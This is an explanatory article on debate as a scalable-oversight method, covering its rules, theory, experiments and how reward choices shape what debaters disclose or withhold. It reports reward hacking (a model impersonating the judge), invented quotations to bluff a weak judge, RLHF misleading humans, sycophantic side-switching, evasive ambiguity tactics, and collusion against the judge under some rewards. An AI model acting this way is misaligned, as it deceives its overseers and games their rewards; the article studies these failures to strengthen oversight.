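# Debate as a method for supervising AI systems, and how its rewards should treat disclosed and withheld arguments

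## What debate is for and how the basic game works

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two models, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict sets each debater's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

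### The supervision problem

Much of a modern language model's training depends on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, developers fit a second model to those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works well as long as people can tell good output from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, et al., 2023) points out that when they cannot, the same procedure trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. For example, a reviewer who cannot find the bug in a program will give it the same score as a correct one, and may score it higher if it looks tidier.

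In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) produced this effect under controlled conditions. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it only for convincing a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its answer was right. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy. Reward kept rising through training, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time before training was a third complete.

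The evidence from human judges is less settled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to assess answers and programs, and reported that RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points with hardly any gain in correctness. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* traces much of this to faults in the experiment. In the question-answering task, the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the critics repaired one of the settings, training raised accuracy to 72% and the apparent deception of the reward model disappeared. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. How strongly ordinary RLHF leads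 models to act on that incentive remains in dispute.

One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's answers. But an alleged flaw may be false, and it may be as hard to judge as the answer, so someone must be able to object to it, then to that objection, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this regress. Two systems answer each other until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

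### The rules

The simplest version of the 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater learns to maximise its own probability of winning, and one side's win is the other's loss.

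For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction along the lines of rewarding whoever said the most useful true thing. The debate is needed only during training. Afterward, a user can ask the question and stop after step 2, because the model has, if all went well, learned to give answers that would survive a debate. A person doesn't have to judge every training debate, because developers can train a model to predict the human verdict and use it for most of them.

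The fifth step makes the reward *constant-sum*, meaning the two payoffs always add up to the same number. In a zero-sum game, that number is zero. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge for eight independent votes on each debate. If six of the eight favour the first debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. In general, one side gets *r* and the other 1 − *r*, so subtracting a half from each payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing either side's incentives.

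Debate aims for honesty by making the two debaters compete, and it relies on each having a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that the reward could apply in advance. Without one, the debaters could tell lies that are consistent with each other and both be rewarded.

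Debaters are trained by *self-play*, in which a model improves by playing against itself. Programs such as AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way. In debate, one set of network weights can play both roles under different prompts, which keeps the sides evenly matched. This matters because a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Self-play also provides a curriculum, because the model starts against another beginner and its opponent improves as it does.

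Self-play is supposed to approach an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, base their formal account of debate on the standard result that, in a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. A designer can therefore ask how well an answer does under best play without knowing which equilibrium the debaters have found. Training may not find one, however. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to refute lies because they get no practice, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

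### Why honesty might win

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false answer has to keep it consistent with everything else the judge can learn. That debater needs a reply to every challenge the opponent might raise, while the opponent only has to find one challenge where the reply fails.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where a user should go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would side with him. Alice then says that the user can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited service delivers a passport in two weeks, and Alice loses if she can't answer this. Her objection holds only if every way of getting a passport is too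 slow, so Bob had to name only one that was fast enough.

A judge who stopped after the third statement would have picked the wrong answer, and one who stopped after the second would have picked Bali without having thought of the passport. The debate should therefore run until neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Most of the subject never came up, including the beaches and the weather in February. The full case for Bali is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large for the judge to read, and the debate follows a single path down it, with each side choosing the branch it thinks most damaging. A debater who switches arguments has conceded, so Alice would have lost if she had answered "Wait, no, Hawaii", since Bali had already beaten Alaska.

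For this to work, refuting one of an opponent's several points has to be enough to win. Human audiences may resist such a rule. It also fits awkwardly with arguments that rely on many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it, but they say this would need testing.

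They present the central claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. One known cause of failure is the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a faulty step that neither debater can find.

### The comparison case: one adviser, no opponent

Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*, a version of the game without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes. A single model or person, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. In their version, a coin flip decides which of two answers the consultant must defend, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

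Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert faces one non-expert who has no independent check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday chatbot use has the same structure whenever a person must decide whether to accept a single model's answer. The answer the consultant defends is chosen by coin flip, so it is right only half the time. A real assistant does better than that on many questions, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges this and also tests *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

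### What a limited judge could decide in principle

To gauge how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as the limit of what a computer can feasibly do.

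Alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one debater may hand it a proposed solution to check, it can decide the problems in NP, a class that includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify. Add an opponent, and the judge can decide whether there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H* still says yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

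∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

where *q* is the question. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover exactly the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So with optimal play on both sides, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

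Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice claims seven. The rules require her to split her claim between the lower and upper halves of the range, and since the true counts are four and two, at least one of her figures must be false. She claims four and three, and Bob points to the upper half. Alice must split again, and says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the second group. After two more rounds, she is left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number for primality. Each round forces Alice to make a new false claim to support the previous one, and halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only *n* rounds.

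The amount the judge must read can also be tiny. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation written as a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other either accepts all of them or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it.

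The theorem, however, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true count for each half, and for long numbers the fastest known method of counting takes exponential time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that this leaves open whether a liar gains the advantage once both sides have realistic limits. They designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. These protocols apply only to questions where the answer has a supporting argument that people could have verified step by step, given enough time.

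The theorem assumes a judge who is slow but never makes mistakes, whereas human judges do make them. Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but do not claim to know that people are above it. Experimental results so far vary with the judge, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports.

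### What the debaters say and what they leave out

In all of these versions, the debaters control what the judge sees. *Disclosure* means stating an argument or a piece of evidence where the judge and the opponent can see it. *Withholding* means leaving out a relevant argument or piece of evidence that the debater has. If Alice knew about the expedited passport service when she raised the passport problem, she withheld it, and the judge found out only because Bob had a reason to mention it. A consultant has no opponent to reveal what the consultant withholds. Michael and colleagues examined judges' mistakes in human consultancies where the judge could not read the story in question and saw only the passages the consultant chose to quote. They attributed 52% of these mistakes to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

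An opposing debater helps the judge only as far as the rules let it disclose relevant evidence. In the one experiment in the 2018 proposal, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest one could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

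Kovařík and Carey make the same point more cleanly. In their model, the answer depends on several separate facts about the world, each debater reveals one fact per turn, and the judge updates correctly on each. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, either one alone can reveal them all, so the true answer wins. With fewer turns, the true answer is not guaranteed to win, and the result depends on which facts the debaters choose to reveal.

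Both debaters in that model know all the facts from the start, so disclosing a fact informs only the judge. Trained models may not know all the same things. Kenton and colleagues' debaters reason in private before they speak, and one may notice something that the other missed. When a debater then uses it to persuade the judge, the opponent also learns it and can look for a way to attack it. Bob's "two weeks" is a good argument because it is specific, but it also gives Alice a figure to compare with the date of the flight. If he had said only that passports can be hurried, Alice would have had less to attack, but the judge would also have had less information to use in deciding.

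## Choosing who speaks, in what order, and what each side sees

Alice could use Bob's "two weeks" against him only because she heard it and still had a turn to reply. Both depend on the debate's format, which also determines who has to defend a claim they may not believe and how much of a debater's thinking anyone else sees.

### Who argues for what

In the simplest arrangement, the experimenter assigns each debater one of two answers. Each debater knows from the start what the opponent will defend, and the judge will hear a case for both answers. But one debater must defend a falsehood, which a model trained to be truthful may try to avoid. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. On one question, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft,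 and the false one was that the policy had concentrated on exploratory research. The researchers worried that debaters would exploit the looseness of such statements and say the same thing in different words, so they required each debater to argue in line with a broader stance. For the false side, this stance was that supersonic aircraft had never existed. A broader stance commits a debater to more than the disputed statement, which gives the opponent more to attack.

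A debater can also choose which answer to defend instead of being assigned one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* introduced *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and its opponent argues for the other. This is closer to real use, where a model usually chooses its own answer, and it lets researchers measure how often the judge accepts the model's answer when it is wrong.

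A debater's choice of side can also depend on what it knows about the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded the views of four models on 145 moral and opinion questions. They then asked each model which side it wanted to defend before a judge whose described personality conflicted with the model's view. All four models changed sides much more often than when they were given no description of the judge. A side chosen this way may therefore reflect the judge's supposed opinions more than the model's own. In the supersonic aircraft debates, the judges' prior beliefs were recorded but not shown to the debaters.

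In *proposer-critic debate*, one model gives an answer and a second assesses or attacks it. Kenton and colleagues use this format for their mathematics problems. Alice writes her own solution rather than defending an assigned one, and Bob critiques it without having to propose an alternative. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because his reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice lost. This reward in effect assigned him to oppose her, even though the prompt allowed him to agree.

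A critique may also leave the judge with much of the work. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even if Bob exposed a bad step, her answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. Another danger is that judges trust a critique too much. In two of the five model pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet once these judges had a critique to read, they checked the answer much less often and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

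### When each side hears the other

Debaters can take turns alternately, so that the second speaker in each round has seen the first speaker's contribution, or simultaneously, so that both write having seen only the earlier rounds. Suppose each debater speaks three times. With alternating turns, the second speaker can respond to all three of the first speaker's speeches, while the first speaker can respond to only two of the second's. With simultaneous turns, each debater can respond to two speeches. This removes the advantage of going second, but it gives both debaters a final speech that the other cannot answer. A debater with an attractive argument that would not survive a reply has a reason to save it for that speech.

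Carro and colleagues compared the two orders, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. With alternating turns, each pair of models held 290 debates, and each model opened half of them. The second speaker should have won about 145 if order made no difference, but it won significantly more in every pairing but one. They attribute this to the second speaker's having an extra chance to attack and the last word.

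The second speaker's advantage may come partly from how sides were chosen. The first speaker picked its side, often to suit the described judge, and the second speaker took the other. The actual judge wasn't told to play that character. Since the models argued more persuasively for positions they believed, some first speakers may have argued less well than they could have. Order also wasn't the main influence on the verdict, since Haiku picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time under either order, whichever models were arguing. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether alternating turns make a judge less accurate.

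Adding rounds gives each side more chances to answer, but also more of the opponent's material to exploit. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, changing the number of turns had little effect. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from letting Alice rebut Bob's critique with their usual judge. The rebuttal did help after they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Without a rebuttal, Bob had learned to bluff this judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice could not respond. When Alice was allowed to rebut, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although Alice also began using capital letters and making accusations.

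### What the judge can check and what stays private

When the debaters have read a text that the judge has not, experimenters often let them quote it, with the quotations checked automatically. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, both the debaters and the judge can see whether a quoted passage really appears in the source article. Quoting gives the judge evidence it could not get for itself and reveals little to an opponent who has the same article. But the check confirms only that the words appear in the article, so a debater can still quote them out of context, and the judge then depends on the opponent to supply the missing lines.

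Private reasoning keeps information from the judge. In the same experiments, the debaters write out their reasoning before they argue, and the judge sees only the argument. Kenton and colleagues hide the reasoning from the opponent too. A debater can therefore try out an argument, notice its weak point and not mention it. If the opponent could read the reasoning, it would learn of the weakness, but debaters trained with their reasoning visible to the opponent would have a reason to stop writing such weaknesses down.

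### The 2020 rules for structured debate

The most detailed set of rules is in *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of trials they had run at OpenAI with people in place of models. Two debaters argued about a physics problem before a judge who understood it less well, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. One problem was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

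At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer, because the dishonest debater could evade questions. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question to change the subject. Dishonest debaters also tried to set up a misleading framework in which several individually true claims led to the wrong answer.

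More careful judges would not have solved this. Barnes explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021 that someone who hears two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge to steer the debate towards the real mistake.

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on, a debate proceeds as follows.

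1. Each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and an objection to it that the other defends.
2. Both debaters write a supporting argument at the same time. It consists of two to four sub-claims, and the whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can be no longer than 250 characters.
3. Both debaters then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can object to a particular sub-claim or to the way the sub-claims fit together. Each debater has 250 characters for all of their objections.
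4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging one, a debater accepts that the whole debate may turn on whether it is sound.
5. If there are any challenged objections, the debate *recurses* on one of them. The disputed claim and the objection to it become the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.
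6. If there are none, or if the debate has reached its limit on rounds, the judge arbitrates. The judge concentrates on the final round and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it.

The debaters move simultaneously so that neither gains an advantage from going first or last. Each must also build their own case, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack their opponent's. At arbitration, the judge must interpret objections that a debater conceded or never raised, and Barnes and colleagues doubted that their instructions for this were correct.

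The fifth step doesn't specify who picks the objection. In their trials, Barnes and colleagues assumed the worst and let the dishonest debater pick. Barnes later described a better method to Filan, in which a debater can give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach it, and make up the lost points by winning, while a dishonest debater facing an honest argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. The penalty also discourages debaters from forcing a draw by steering towards a question that nobody can settle.

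### How ambiguity lets a debater escape

When a recursive debate narrows to one sub-claim, it loses the context that made the sub-claim's meaning clear, and the 250-character limit leaves little room to restore it. A dishonest debater can then change what a word means depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacks.

Alice and Bob's count of the primes below 16 worked because every range in it had exact ends. Barnes and colleagues give an example where one range does not. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims nine. The debate narrows to the dishonest debater's claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). There are three primes up to 5, so the dishonest debater needs two more and claims that there are two "between 5 and 10".

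If "between" includes 5, the second range does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but 5 belongs to both ranges, so adding three and two counts it twice. If "between" excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime. The argument fails on either reading, but until the debater says which one they mean, they can use the first to defend the figure of two and the second to defend the addition.

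In general, the debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but the meaning of X that is true is different from the meaning that implies Y. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a milder one when challenged. In the physics debates, one debater argued that an iceberg in a full tub floats lower once its trapped air has escaped, and that the tub overflows because the iceberg's displacement has increased. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not, and the tub overflows only if the total displacement increases.

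The judge can't just penalise vagueness, because such a tight character limit will make an honest debater vague too. Asking for a definition mid-debate uses up the judge's limited attention, and by then the opponent may know which definition they need.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues respond to this with *cross-examination*. Instead of making an argument, a debater can question a copy of the opponent from just after the opponent wrote the relevant words, so the copy has no information about what happened next. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't see the rest of the questioning.

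In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs for greater than, less than and equal to. The copy has to answer without knowing whether the honest debater will attack the figure or the addition. It says that the range covers numbers greater than 5, up to and including 10. That range contains only one prime, so the honest debater attacks the figure. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. If the copy answered at random, asking it several times would produce a contradiction that the honest debater could show the judge.

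The copy can also refuse to commit itself. For example, it might reply that a question about whether some statement C is true is badly framed. If the debater relies on C later, the opponent can show the judge this reply. A debater who stays vague therefore can't use any claim they have declined to affirm, and they need some specific claims to build an argument. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

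Cross-examination forces a debater to disclose to the opponent things it might have preferred to withhold, while the judge sees only the answers the opponent selects. This can hurt an honest debater. Suppose a copy of an honest debater gives a careless answer one time in ten. If the opponent asks ten times, the chance of at least one careless answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the opponent can show the judge that answer and leave out the rest.

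Barnes and colleagues also claim that cross-examination extends what debate can settle in theory, from PSPACE to a class called NEXP. In the original game, a limited judge cannot settle anything beyond PSPACE, because a computer could search through every possible debate with only enough memory to hold one transcript. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE, and computer scientists think it is larger.

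Suppose a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its memory at each step is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and gives a loose description of the memory halfway through. One reading of the description may fit the first half and another may fit the second, so the honest debater doesn't know which half to attack. But the honest debater can ask an early copy of the opponent for the value of any single bit at any step. If the copy answers consistently, its answers define a complete record of the computation that nobody has to write down. Because the final result is false, at least one step in that record must be wrong, and the judge can check that step by reading only a few bits. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to repair the step, the early copy's answer will contradict the change.

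The result assumes that the honest debater can find the wrong step in an exponentially long record. Barnes told Filan that real models clearly cannot solve arbitrary problems in NEXP, and that she had become more worried about this assumption. The argument also requires each debater to know how the other would answer. Barnes expected this to hold if the two were copies of one model and shared *activations*, the values a network computes as it runs. Debaters with private reasoning, such as those Kenton and colleagues trained, share the network's weights but cannot see each other's reasoning, so one may not be able to predict the other's answers.

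Cross-examination also makes training harder, because a debater must agree with earlier copies of itself while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. Teammates must make the same move or lose, all four players are identical, and neither team can confer in secret. Any reasoning that leads both teammates to rock is equally available to their opponents, who will play paper. Barnes and colleagues therefore think the game has no equilibrium, which would mean self-play has no stable strategy to converge on. Their evidence that cross-examination helps in practice is several promising examples from debates between people. People can't be copied, so one substitute for questioning an earlier copy was to return to the earlier round whenever an answer was surprising, fix that answer, and replay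 the debate from there.

### Anthropic's 2023 trial

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic preferred not to impose a structure on debates. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes their plan, in which the judge reads a single continuous debate and weighs all of it, and the debaters and the judge learn through training which kinds of argument work. They expected this to be less brittle than recursion, but accepted that some questions would become very resource-intensive or even impossible to settle.

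The first trial was much simpler than the plan, because in earlier attempts Anthropic's models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. Each debater wrote one opening statement and never saw the other's, though it could try to rebut arguments the opponent might make.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long passages, with the choices cut from four to two. The debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. An automatic check labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. All the models started from versions of Claude 2. A debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer, so the two rewards added up to zero. Each argument also earned a bonus from a model trained to predict human preferences,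 although this later proved unnecessary. The researchers trained the judge at the same time, by showing it the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and kept 500 others for testing.

The judge's accuracy on the test questions was 73.1% before training, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, which saw the questions but no arguments, stayed at about 67%. The trained debaters beat their earlier versions, but the judge did not become noticeably more accurate when both debaters were stronger, so the increase seems to come mostly from the judge's own training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later cited this trial as failing to show a significant increase in judge accuracy.

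In one of the published debates, the judge missed a possible rebuttal because one debater could not see the other's argument. The question was whether a character called Dan had brought another, called Blote, to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer was the prison. The debater defending it quoted a passage in which Dan and Blote's vehicle passes through a barred door, but the check labelled this quotation unverified. The debater defending the factory had three verified quotations. In one of them, Blote looks around, decides that "this must be the assembly area" and remarks on the "bar-type construction" of the machines. If the debater defending the prison had read this, it could have pointed out that one would expect to find bars in a prison.

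Anthropic's debaters could therefore state their best evidence without risk that the opponent would use it, but the judge had to assess that evidence without hearing a reply. Other formats make a different trade-off between protecting a debater's evidence and letting the opponent answer it.

| Format | What the opponent can exploit | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Nothing, because there is no opponent | Any challenge except the judge's own questions |
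| One statement each, with neither debater seeing the other's | Nothing the other debater says | Any direct reply to either argument |
| Simultaneous turns over several rounds | Everything from earlier rounds | A reply to either final speech |
| Alternating turns | For the second speaker, every speech the first makes; for the first speaker, every speech but the last | A reply to the second speaker's final speech |
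| Proposer and critic, without a rebuttal | The proposer's whole visible answer | The proposer's response to false criticism |
| Proposer and critic, with a rebuttal | The proposer's answer and the critic's critique, but not the rebuttal | The critic's response to the rebuttal |
| Recursion on one challenged objection | Any sub-claim, and any gap between sub-claims | The branches that the debate did not follow, and much of the context |
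| Recursion with cross-examination | Also any definition or inconsistency that an earlier copy reveals | The answers that the questioner chose not to show |

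## Setting the reward for winning

When a debate's format lets an opponent use what a debater discloses, the reward determines whether the debater still gains by disclosing it. The same argument before the same judge can be worth stating or withholding, depending only on how the developers turn the judge's verdict into a number.

### Turning a verdict into a payment

Suppose Alice and Bob defend different answers, and at the end of the debate the judge assigns probability *p* to Alice's answer being right and 1 − *p* to Bob's. Developers can reward the two debaters in several ways.

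| Reward | Alice receives | Bob receives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 1 if *p* is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Probability | *p* | 1 − *p* | 1 |
| Log-odds | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | 0 |
| Log-probability | log *p* | log(1 − *p*) | Depends on *p* |

The win-or-lose reward ignores the margin, so Alice gets the same reward at 0.51 as at 0.99. With the probability reward, every percentage point adds the same amount. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a variant centred on zero. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, its debater gets a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. Bowman also wants the judge to stay at 50-50 until someone has made a fully satisfactory case, even if one debater has clearly argued better. A debater can then earn a reward only by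 producing evidence that settles the question.

The log-odds reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.80 the odds are 4 to 1, and the reward is 1.39. At 0.50 it is zero. This scale suits a judge who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Evidence that is three times as likely if Alice is right as if Bob is right multiplies her odds by three, which adds 1.10 to her reward whatever her odds were before. With *p* as the reward, the same evidence would add 0.25 if she started at 0.50, but only 0.06 if she started at 0.90. In 2023, Anthropic rewarded its debaters with the difference in raw scores, which was a log-odds reward provided that the raw scores were the ones a language model normally converts into probabilities.

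*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters on three of these rewards and had them debate each other. The log-odds model won 42% of the time against the model trained on *p*, and the log-probability model won 41%. These win rates measure how persuasive the debaters became, not which reward led them to disclose more.

All of these rewards need a value for *p*, and a good one can be hard to get. When the same researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to write down its confidence, its answers were too extreme. They then fine-tuned it on human verdicts and used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as the next word. Without a correction like this, the judge's *p* is nearly always close to 0 or 1, which makes the probability reward almost the same as a win-or-lose reward.

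Kenton and colleagues use the share of eight verdicts that a debater wins instead of asking the judge for a probability. Suppose the judge would pick Alice 80% of the time. A single verdict gives her a reward of 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The average of eight verdicts has the same mean, 0.80, but a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the training signal is much less noisy. Rewarding a win on a single random verdict gives Alice the same incentive as a reward of *p*, since her expected reward is 0.80 either way. The win-or-lose reward differs only if the judge reliably picks the side it thinks is more likely to be right, or if the developers take the majority of many verdicts.

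However, a share of votes doesn't quite measure confidence. A judge who is 60% confident in Alice and always votes for the likelier side will give her all eight votes. A unanimous vote also makes the log-odds infinite, so developers who use the log-odds of the vote share as the reward need to cap it.

### Why the payments should add up to a constant

If the total paid to the two debaters can vary, both may prefer the same outcome and gain by cooperating against the judge.

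The log-probability reward can give both debaters a higher average reward for withholding evidence than for an honest contest. If the judge ends at 0.50, each debater receives −0.69. If the judge ends at 0.99, the winner receives −0.01 and the loser −4.61. Suppose each debater is equally likely to have the right answer, and an honest contest always leaves the judge 99% sure of it. Each debater then averages −2.31. If both withhold their decisive evidence and leave the judge undecided, each gets −0.69. Either could do better in a single debate by breaking this arrangement, which might be enough to end it between independent debaters. But debaters that share one set of weights are well placed to sustain it, because anything one learns about withholding evidence, the other learns too.

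Other rewards would encourage the opposite arrangement. Suppose a developer gave Alice a reward of *p*² and Bob a reward of (1 − *p*)². They would get 0.25 each if the judge were undecided, while if the judge were certain, the winner would receive 1 and the loser nothing. The debaters could agree that whoever speaks second will argue feebly so that the first speaker wins. By taking turns to go first, they would average 0.50 each, and the verdict would not depend on the question.

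If one debater's reward is *p* and the other's is 1 − *p*, their rewards always add up to 1, so no agreement between them can raise the total, even across many debates. This removes their shared reason to deceive the judge, but each debater can still gain by deceiving the judge on its own.

Minor rules can unintentionally change the sum of the debaters' rewards. If a draw paid each debater 0.6, both would prefer a certain draw to an even chance of winning, and they could get one by keeping the question unsettled. Kenton and colleagues found in early experiments that allowing draws worked no better than training Alice without an opponent, though they did not attribute this to cooperation. Their penalties for overlong critiques also make the sum vary, but each penalizes a debater for its own writing and gives the pair no shared interest in a particular verdict.

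### What a debater will disclose when it is ahead or behind

Even among constant-sum rewards, the choice of reward affects what the debaters say. Suppose the judge gives Alice a probability of 0.80, and she is considering a new argument. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will raise her probability to 0.90, and a 30% chance that Bob will use it against her and lower her probability to 0.45.

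With *p* as the reward, she expects 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.765 if she discloses the argument and 0.80 if she doesn't, so she withholds it. With the win-or-lose reward, she is certain to win if she withholds it and has a 70% chance if she discloses it, so she withholds it again. With log-odds as the reward, she expects 1.48 if she discloses it and 1.39 if she doesn't, so she discloses it.

Now suppose Alice is behind, at 0.30. Her new argument has a 30% chance of taking her to 0.55 and a 70% chance of dropping her to 0.15. This time, only the win-or-lose reward gives her a reason to speak.

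| Reward | At 0.80, withhold | At 0.80, disclose | At 0.30, withhold | At 0.30, disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | **1** | 0.70 | 0 | **0.30** |
| Probability | **0.80** | 0.765 | **0.30** | 0.27 |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | **1.48** | **−0.85** | −1.15 |
| Log-probability | **−0.22** | −0.31 | **−1.20** | −1.51 |

None of these rewards leads Alice to disclose in both situations.

Under a win-or-lose reward, a leading debater gains nothing by going from 0.80 to 0.90, because it wins either way. A trailing debater can take risks without reducing its reward, since it is already losing. That may bring out a good argument that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it gives a debater who has run out of good arguments just as much reason to bluff.

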